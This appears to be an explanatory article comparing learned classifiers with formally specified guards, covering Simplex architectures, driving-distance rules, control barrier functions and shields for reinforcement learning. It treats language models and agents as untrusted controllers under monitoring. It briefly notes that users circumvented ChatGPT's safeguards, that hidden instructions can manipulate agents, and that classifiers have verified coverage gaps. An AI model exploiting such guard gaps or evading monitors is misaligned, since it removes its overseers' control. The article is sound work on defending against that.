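# Learned classifiers and formally specified guards as the last line of control

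## What is a last line of control, and what are the two ways to build one?

The last line of control in an automated system is the final automatic check on a proposed output or action before it takes effect. Control engineers have worked on such checks for aircraft and other machines for several decades, and developers of language models now put them around chatbots and software agents. There are two main ways to build one. A developer can train a neural network on examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs, then block whatever it scores as too risky. Or an engineer can state mathematically what must never happen, model how the system behaves, and derive the check from both.

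For example, in May 2016 a student pilot fainted in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS projects the path that a recovery manoeuvre would take if it began now, and flies the manoeuvre when that path meets the stored terrain plus a buffer.

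A chatbot's answer can end in a similar way. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, which many applications show to the user as they arrive. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, describes classifiers, separate from the model, that monitor this stream and stop the answer partway when they detect a likely policy violation. The developer's program then receives a stop reason of "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. A refusal that the model itself writes arrives as ordinary text.

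In both events, a proposed action is checked before it takes effect. The proposal comes from an untrusted controller, meaning a capable component that nobody has verified, which is the pilot in one case and the language model in the other. A guard is any component that checks the controller's proposals and can allow, block or replace them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a guard for software agents as a function that takes the history of actions already carried out, the newly proposed action and any scores attached to it, and returns "allow", "block" or a substitute action before anything irreversible happens. Auto GCAS substitutes an action, while Anthropic's classifiers block, and they can block only the rest of an answer because the words already on the user's screen have taken effect. The block also doesn't settle what happens to the request, since Anthropic advises developers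 to retry refused requests on another Claude model.

A guard can fail in two directions. Its miss rate is the share of violating proposals that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable proposals that it blocks:

- miss rate = P(guard allows | proposal violates the rule)
- false-block rate = P(guard blocks | proposal is acceptable)

A guard can bring its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or its false-block rate to zero by blocking nothing. The miss rate is a share of violations and the false-block rate is a share of acceptable proposals, and these groups can differ greatly in size. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals violate the rule, and a guard has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%. It stops 95 violations and lets 5 through, but it also blocks 99 acceptable proposals, so more than half of its interventions are mistakes. Which error matters more depends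 on the setting. Auto GCAS's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. For lift doors the priority is reversed, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening unnecessarily.

### Coded, specified, verified

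Guards described as "rule-based" deserve quite different amounts of trust. The simplest are symbolic guardrails, which are rules that ordinary program code enforces around a software agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that can cancel tickets. Before each cancellation, a line of code compares the user's identifier with the ticket owner's. The same inputs always give the same answer, and persuasive wording cannot change the comparison. But in the paper's version the agent supplies the user's identifier as part of the call, so the code shows only that the two identifiers match. Some other check, such as a login step, is needed to establish that the person typing owns the ticket.

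A formal specification makes that gap visible. It consists of a precise statement of what must never happen, together with the model of the system in which people are to read the statement. For the airline it might be "no cancellation ever takes effect unless the ticket's owner has logged in and requested it", plus an account of every call that can change the booking database. Now there is something separate from the code against which to judge the code. Hobbs and colleagues give a physical example, in which a wingman must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft at the same altitude. With the two positions written as (x_L, y_L) and (x_W, y_W), the constraint is

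√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

The formula is exact but not enough to keep the aircraft apart. A wingman 31 metres away and closing fast satisfies it but may be unable to turn in time. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time. The guard therefore needs the safe set, which contains the states from which some available action can keep the system within its rules for all future time. Working out that set requires both the rule and a model of how quickly the car can brake or the aircraft can turn.

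Most such rules are safety properties, the technical term for rules that can only be broken at a specific point in time. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and moves money. "Never transfer more than a fixed daily cap to one recipient" is a safety property because a particular transfer would break it. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not one, because the confirmation might always come later.

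A guard counts as verified only when someone has proved that it enforces its specification. Hong and colleagues tested each of their coded guards on benchmark data, which is useful but is not a proof. Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Hobbs and colleagues describe verification as asking whether the builders built the system right, and validation as asking whether they built the right system. A verified guard can still fail validation if its rule describes the wrong hazard.

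Some learned filters also start from written rules, which makes the two kinds of guard easier to confuse. A learned filter is a guard whose decision comes from a trained classifier that scores text, actions or a model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content to generate training examples. The resulting guard is a learned filter because it blocks whatever its training leads it to score highly. A formally specified guard enforces a rule written in mathematical or logical form, whether or not anyone has proved that it does so.

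### Inductive and deductive checking

Hong and colleagues describe the two approaches as inductive and deductive. An inductive check generalises from examples. Training produces a function that gives each proposal x a score s(x), and the guard blocks the proposal when s(x) reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ reduces misses and increases false blocks. The procedure gives no guarantee about how the function will score a proposal unlike any in its training data, so developers measure its error rates on test examples and hope that real use resembles those examples.

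A deductive check draws a conclusion from premises. In the simplest version, the model is a function F that gives the next state from the current state x and a proposed action u, and the guard allows u only if F(x, u) lies in the safe set. If the model and the safe set are right, the conclusion holds for every proposed action, including ones no designer imagined, so the guard can sit behind a controller that nobody understands. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real system departs significantly from the model.

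| | Learned filter (inductive) | Formally specified guard (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs before use | Labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable proposals, and a threshold | A rule in mathematical or logical form, and a model of how the system responds |
| Needs at each decision | The text, action or activations to score | The proposed action and the current state, from sensors or records |
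| Returns | A score, which the threshold converts into allow or block | Allow, block, or a substitute action that keeps to the rule |
| Grounds for trusting it | Error rates on test examples | An argument from the rule and the model, at best a proof |
| Usual cause of a miss | A violation unlike the training examples | A rule that omits the hazard, or a wrong model or sensor reading |

Real guards often combine the two approaches. Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check exactly whether a recipient is on the list, but whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge, such as a classifier, can assess. The rule's logic is deductive but one of its premises is inductive, so any guarantee depends on the judge being right.

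### Three positions

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls (2026)* offers rough criteria for when a check at run time makes sense. The event must be observable before it happens, the decision rule must be determinate enough, the intervention must be tolerable, and later review must come too late to help. The diving F-16 meets all four. A chatbot explaining chemistry meets most, but people disagree about whether its decision rule can be determinate enough, and much of the dispute over the two approaches follows from that.

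Hong and colleagues argue for formal guarantees because a company that must answer for its agent's mistakes needs to know whether certain actions can be "ruled out", even under attack. They say the company cannot learn this from how the agent usually behaves. On an airline customer-service benchmark, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke an enforceable rule from 52% to 20%. Adding coded checks cut it to zero, though only for the rules the checks covered.

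In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious approach for AI systems in general: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. They do not think testing alone can give that assurance. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. The comparison is encouraging where the physics is known, as it is for aircraft, but less relevant to text, for which nobody has an equivalent of the theory of loads.

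Advocates of learned filters start from that gap. The rules that Sharma and colleagues use as examples permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with purifying certain chemicals. Telling the two apart depends on what a passage means and what it would help a reader do. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), who want formal guarantees for filters, concede in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over text. In computer vision, a verifier can check whether tiny changes to the pixels alter the result, but researchers have found no equally meaningful notion of a small change to a sentence. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of a concept like harm must be incomplete for theoretical reasons, so more careful drafting would not fix it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves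 accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using definitions for particular contexts or several specifications at once.

Other critics attack the world model instead of the rule. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things about the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even with a world model and a specification, someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Both arguments show how much of a formal guarantee depends on work that no proof covers, though neither shows that a classifier would do better.

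How widely these objections apply depends on what the guard inspects. Code can read the names and arguments of a software agent's actions, but an essay has no such structure. Hong and colleagues judged 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks enforceable in code. But they looked only at requirements precise enough to check, and just seven of the 80 benchmarks they surveyed stated any.

A third group wants both kinds of guard. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, say that conventional software restrictions lack awareness of context and can make a versatile agent much less useful. They also consider it inadequate to rely on a model's judgement, because attackers can manipulate it with instructions hidden in what the model reads. Google Cloud accordingly describes two layers, with deterministic policy engines outside the model and AI-based defences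 alongside them. Hong and colleagues arrive at a similar arrangement, in which code enforces whatever it can and learned judges handle the rest. A designer who combines the two must still decide which guard prevails when they disagree.

### What would count as evidence

Coverage comes first, because a guard that enforces its rule perfectly still can't protect against a hazard outside the rule. Auto GCAS's requirements, for instance, sensibly forbid it to activate during landings and aerial refuelling, so no proof about its recovery manoeuvre applies to a crash during landing. For a learned filter, the equivalent question is whether the training and test examples resemble the harm that people fear.

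Proof can then show that the guard enforces what its specification covers, under the model's assumptions. It can also show that a guard has gaps. Kezins and colleagues formally checked the final layer of three toxicity classifiers they had trained and found that each would pass as harmless some points inside regions built from known harmful examples. They could not turn those points back into actual prompts, so the result shows a gap in each classifier's coverage but not an attack that exploits it.

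Resistance to attack needs separate evidence because an adversary looks for the cases that an average leaves out. Developers usually test it by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the guard. As Kezins and colleagues point out, a failed red-teaming effort shows only that the attacks tried did not work. A failed effort is more informative when the attackers were skilled, had plenty of time and knew how the guard worked.

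The remaining evidence is the record in service, such as the 13 pilots whom Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving. A count of saves should be read alongside counts of misses and false activations, and even a spotless record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system runs for n independent hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n per hour. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation limits the worst failures to about one per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate from experience alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and an attacker who studies a guard deliberately changes the conditions it faces.

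## How does a verified backup controller take over from an untrusted one?

Lui Sha and his colleagues devised the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It has two controllers, a complicated one that nobody can verify and a simple one that engineers can, and a switch that selects which controller's commands reach the machine. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Auto GCAS has this form, with the pilot as the untrusted controller and a fixed roll and pull-up as the backup. Engineers use the term run time assurance for all designs that monitor an untrusted controller and alter its commands to keep the system safe.

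*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a much faster one. The fast program runs first, inside a small verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer limits how long it can take. When it finishes, one pass through the list checks whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program sorts.

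Machines are harder to check because there is often no quick way to tell whether a steering command is right. Sha therefore checks only whether the backup could still recover after the machine had carried out the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is wrong. He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

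### The test at each control cycle

A digital controller issues commands at regular intervals, often many times a second. In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the guard repeats four steps at every interval:

1. It reads the current state x and the untrusted controller's proposed command u_des.
2. It uses the model F to predict the next state, F(x, u_des).
3. If that state lies in a region from which the backup controller can keep the rule for ever, it passes u_des to the machine.
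4. If not, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

Engineers often call the region in step 3 the recoverable region. It can be smaller than the safe set because it excludes states from which this backup could not keep the system safe, even if some other action could.

The car in the earlier example is heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour, or about 45 m/s. A car that brakes at b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so this one needs about 125 metres if its brakes can manage 8 m/s². At that speed, the safe set begins about 125 metres from the wall, and a car 100 metres away has broken no rule but is certain to crash. If the backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps to be gentler on the passengers, its recoverable region begins at about 250 metres. A car 200 metres away is then in the safe set, since hard braking would save it, but outside this backup's recoverable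 region.

The guard also needs the look-ahead in step 2. At ten control cycles a second, the car covers about 4.5 metres per cycle. If the car is 128 metres from the wall and the untrusted controller proposes to hold its speed, the car will be about 123.5 metres away at the next cycle, too close to stop even with full braking. A guard with the stronger backup must therefore brake now, while the car is still inside the region.

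### Why the untrusted controller drops out of the argument

Suppose the machine starts in the recoverable region. If the guard accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is in the region. If it rejects the command, the backup acts, and by definition the backup keeps the machine in the region. Either way, the machine is still in the region at the next cycle, and the same reasoning applies. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller picks its commands, so that controller could be a pilot, a neural network or a random number generator.

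This saves a lot of work. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they update that controller. Sha's other example is a hospital pump that gives a patient more painkiller at the press of a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump still has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

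The argument rests on several assumptions. Sha says that engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it keeps working through every fault the designers planned for. The model F and the reading of the current state must also be correct. Where the model is uncertain, a guard can predict every next state that a gust or a slippery road might produce and accept the command only if all of them lie in the region, so it rejects more commands as uncertainty grows. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the untrusted controller, not replace it.

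Finding the region is the hard part. For a simple system, engineers can calculate it in advance, and for one with finitely many states, a program can derive it from a logical rule, which produces a shield. For something as complicated as an aircraft, the guard can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it breaks no rule and ends somewhere the machine can remain indefinitely. A car can stop, and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its designers may use a circle that it can keep flying. Simulation takes less calculation in advance, but noise and model error can make the prediction less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

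With simulation, the backup also does not have to find a safe manoeuvre every time. If it finds none from the next state, the guard rejects the command and the machine follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check. According to Hobbs and colleagues, even a black-box program such as a neural network can therefore propose the backup manoeuvres, provided that something trustworthy checks each one.

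### How far behind is safe?

On a shared road, unlike in the wall example, the obstacle moves and someone else controls it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules are meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. They do not guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into checkable conditions.

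The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The worst case the rule allows for is that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car is slow to react and may even be speeding up. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking it assumes of the front car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

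| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it brakes | 10 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates meanwhile | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + ρa)²/(2 b_min) | Distance it then needs to stop from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| v_f²/(2 b_max) | Distance the front car covers while stopping (subtracted) | 25 m |
| d | Minimum safe distance | 40.4 m |

The formula compares only the points where the two cars come to rest, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision too. Because the front car brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. In the example, the front car stops after 2.5 seconds and the rear car after 5.75, by which time the 40.4-metre gap has almost closed.

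Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous when the gap falls below d, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. A Simplex guard takes over before the machine leaves the recoverable region, but this guard can wait until the gap is below d because d already allows for the response time. When several cars are nearby, the guard calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the lowest.

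A car that responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction, much as in the argument for Simplex. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof for travel along a lane.

The safety guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a car 40.4 metres behind that brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it. A designer could remove the assumption by setting b_max to infinity, which treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. The safe distance in the example then rises to 65.4 metres. If the cars are five metres long and all drive at 20 m/s with exactly the minimum gap, one lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the shorter distance and about 1,020 at the longer one. Shalev-Shwartz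 and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, since they define what a driver is entitled to assume about everyone else. That seems right to me, because a proof can't determine how much traffic a city should give up for a wider margin.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex guard either leaves a command alone or throws it out. If the backup is full braking, passengers feel every intervention, and rapid switching back and forth can wear out the machinery. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside a chosen region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a guard that solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

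choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the one the untrusted controller issued. The second limits how fast the system may approach the edge. The designer picks α, which can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a positive constant times h. Well inside the region, h is large and the system may approach the edge quickly, but the permitted speed falls as h shrinks. At the edge, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall further, and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. If a disturbance pushes the system outside the region, −α(h) becomes positive and the condition forces h back up.

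Ames and colleagues use the method for cruise control, with h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. Suppose τ is 1.5 seconds, α(h) is 0.5h, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the driving software commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². At 40 metres, h is 10 and the condition allows up to 3.3 m/s², so the command passes unchanged. At 33 metres, h is 3 and the limit is 1 m/s², so the guard halves the acceleration. At 30 metres, h is zero and the car may not accelerate.

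Hobbs and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of an object accelerating towards an obstacle. The Simplex guards switched from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the barrier filters reduced acceleration gradually. The filters were also slightly more conservative, because α begins to restrict the command before the object reaches the edge.

The optimisation problem sometimes has no solution. Suppose the following car is 30 metres behind, still at 20 m/s, and the car ahead is doing only 5 m/s. To keep the time gap, the following car would have to brake at 10 m/s², but its brakes can manage only 8 m/s². It can still avoid a crash, but no available command satisfies the condition, because the chosen h does not account for how quickly the cars are closing. The guarantee holds only if every state in the region has at least one admissible command, so the designer still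 has to find a safe set. Ames and colleagues give one way to build a suitable h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking. Their h is the smallest margin the system would have at any point if it began that manoeuvre now. A barrier filter built this way still depends on a backup manoeuvre, even if the machine never performs it in full.

If h is just the distance to a wall, its rate of change depends on the car's speed. Braking takes time to change the speed, so no braking command, however hard, can change dh/dt instantly. Ames and colleagues deal with this by also placing conditions on higher derivatives of h, and they use the method to make a simulated two-legged robot land its feet on stepping stones.

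Rules can also clash, since a command that satisfies one barrier may violate another. Simplex designs have the same problem when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that handles the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary. They recommend giving a barrier filter a backup controller for when its optimisation finds no solution.

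### Handing control back

Once the backup has taken over, the guard needs a rule for when to return control to the untrusted controller. Some guards do so as soon as that controller's proposed command passes the test again. Others keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In the original Simplex architecture, the untrusted controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. That is safe, but it can mean abandoning the task. Returning control immediately is riskier, because a controller that has just proposed a bad command may well propose another.

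*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the untrusted neural network automatically, but only once there is an extra margin, and retrains the network while the backup is in control. In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target without coming within 0.2 metres of an obstacle. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it needs another 0.2 metres to stop, plus a centimetre to allow for anything that protrudes between two sensors. At that speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It brakes to a halt, picks a safe direction at random and moves off. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for five more time steps at full speed. The size of this margin affects how often control switches, but not safety, since the guard still tests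 every command.

While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. The system simulates one step of each command and scores the result. A command that would leave the recoverable region loses 20,000 points, one that reaches the target gains 10,000, and any other loses more points the further the rover is from the target. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to get higher scores.

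The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the guard, using the same 1,000 starting points for both.

| Outcome of 1,000 rover runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
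| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million extra samples of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrates on the places where the network gets into trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, and eight unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs are still far too many for a network without a guard.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nobody can take back an excessive dose, so the backup can only turn off the pump. The network went from proposing an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs to doing so in none. The researchers had deliberately under-trained it at first, so this improvement is less impressive than it sounds.

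A guard can keep a machine safe throughout training without making the network any safer by itself, as an experiment with a simulated pendulum showed. In one version, the backup's command replaced each bad command, and the network learned from the replacement. When tested afterwards without the guard, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. In the other version, the network learned from its own bad commands, each with a heavy penalty, and it proposed no unrecoverable commands in the same test. The results were the same with two learning algorithms.

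### The cost of switching too early

Guards tend to step in more often than they need to, because engineers can rarely work out the recoverable region exactly. No general method can compute exactly which states a system can reach when it mixes continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, so verification tools overestimate the set of reachable states. If the overestimate includes an unsafe state, the tool cannot certify the backup from that starting point, even if the backup would have kept the system safe. The guard then overrules the untrusted controller unnecessarily, and the system performs worse.

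*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with a small certified region and enlarges it as the system runs. In the paper's toy example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the untrusted controller tries to make it as high as possible. The first analysis certifies only the range from −1 to 2. When the untrusted controller tries to move x to 4, the tool checks whether the backup could recover from there, finds that it could, and extends the region. At 6, the existing backup would let x exceed its limit, so the tool searches for a short sequence of commands that brings x back down and adds it to the backup. By repeating this process, the tool eventually certifies everything up to 8.

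They also tried the method on a simulated racing car at the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. On a desktop computer, the ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds and a new proof took less than a second. A racing car travels far in that time, but the backup can drive while the proof runs, and the untrusted controller can use the larger region on a later lap. Most of the new proofs came in the first lap.

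How large an area to try to certify around each new state is a matter of judgement. With small areas, the tool made 2,945 extensions in seven and a half laps and the backup stepped in 123 times. With areas four times as wide, it needed only 803 extensions, but more of its attempts failed and the backup stepped in 268 times. Repairing the backup was much slower. Ten laps took four hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues suggest doing the repairs in a simulator before using the real machine.

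Some interventions are necessary however large the region is. In another of their simulations, an untrusted controller kept pouring water into a pair of tanks, and the backup had to keep closing the valve to stop them overflowing. The number of interventions alone therefore cannot show that a guard is too cautious.

The developers of Auto GCAS used a pilot study to decide when an automatic recovery would be too early. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, pilots in the 1995 study flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For low-level flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection but fewer unwanted recoveries.

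## How is a shield computed from a written rule?

A program computes a shield from the written rule and a finite model of the system, so a shield doesn't need the hand-designed backup controller that a Simplex guard does. The shield allows only actions after which the system can still follow the rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Without a guard, such a learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it, so it needs one during training as well as afterwards.

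The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The learner opens and closes the valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of events. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Two of them are enough for the tank: G ("always") means that something holds at every step from now on, and X ("next") means that it holds at the following step. With one step per second, the rule has four parts:

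- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))
- G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The third part requires that if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

A program can translate any safety property in this notation into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that keeps only as much of the past as the rule needs. Six states are enough for the valve, because it can be open or closed, with two, one or no seconds left before the setting may change. A second automaton describes how the tank's level can move. The program combines the two, which gives states such as "8 litres, valve open, one second to wait".

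### Solving a small tank by hand

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres instead of 100, and the level is always a whole number. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. The nine levels from 1 to 9 are acceptable, so there are 54 combined states.

The program treats these states as the board of a two-player game. One player sets the valve. The other picks how far the level moves, within the limits of the model, and wins if the rule is ever broken. This second player stands for everything outside the controller's power, which here means the flow of water. The program finds the states from which the controller could lose, and deletes them in rounds:

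1. Any state at 0 litres, or at 10 or more, has already lost.
2. If the valve must stay open for at least another second and the tank holds 8 or 9 litres, the level could reach 10, so these states go. So do the states with 1 litre in which the valve must stay closed.
3. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the tank holds 6 or 7 litres, it could hold 8 or 9 a second later with one second still to wait. The previous round deleted those states, so these go too. So does the state with 2 litres and two more seconds closed.
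4. Another pass finds nothing to delete, and the program stops.

Removing nine states leaves 45, which form the winning region, or safe set, for this rule and model. The shield allows every action that leads to another state in the region however the water flows.

| Level when the valve is free to change | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2–3 litres | Either | Must stay open |
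| 4–7 litres | Must stay closed | Either |
| 8–9 litres | Must stay closed | Must close |

Opening a closed valve at 4 litres is risky even though the tank is less than half full, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds and the level could rise to 6, 8 and 10. Closing an open valve at 3 litres is also risky, because the level could fall to 2, 1 and 0.

The full-size tank gives a game of 602 states, which a computer solves in under a second. Its shield never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and once the valve has opened, keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The lower threshold is the same as for the small tank, and the upper one is 90 litres higher.

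If a leak made the tank lose 2 litres a second, it would be empty two seconds after the valve closed at 4 litres. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller wins whenever the system departs from the model like this, because the shield only has to work in systems that match the model.

### Before the learner or after it

A shield can be placed before or after the learner. If it comes before, it supplies a list of allowed actions at each step, and the learner chooses from the list. This requires a learner that can accept a changing list. If the shield comes after, it checks each action the learner chooses and replaces any that are unsafe. This works even with a finished controller that nobody can alter and that has no information about the shield.

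In both places, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if events that the model permits could then break the rule, whatever the controller did later. The shield allows every other action, whereas a Simplex guard usually has one backup command.

Minimal interference determines when the shield replaces an action, but not which action it substitutes. In the original design, the replacement is any safe action, fixed in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses the safe command closest to the proposed one and describes the best choice of replacement as an open problem. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

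When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer can either penalize the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the rejected action gets the replacement's reward, the learner may come to prefer it because the shield always replaces it with a good one. Neither option guarantees that the trained controller will be safe on its own, so the shield has to stay on after training.

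### Does a shield slow learning down?

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments it didn't, and it often helped. They tried four tasks:

| Task | Rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small grid | Do not hit walls or another robot, or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | No crashes and faster learning; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
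| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | No violations, and the same scores |
| Water tank | The rule above | Reached the best policy much sooner |

Part of the gain on the grids probably comes from extra learning updates. When the shield rejected an action, the learner could update its estimates for both that action and its replacement. When it ranked three actions, it could make up to four updates in a single step. On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest path. The tasks were small, and the researchers had an exact model of the grids.

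In a later study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained neural networks to play a two-player version of Snake. Shielded networks did better during training in every case. But with the shield removed, most of them behaved less safely than networks trained without one, even when they had received negative rewards for blocked moves. Designers therefore can't count on penalties alone to keep a network safe once its shield is removed, although penalties were enough in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

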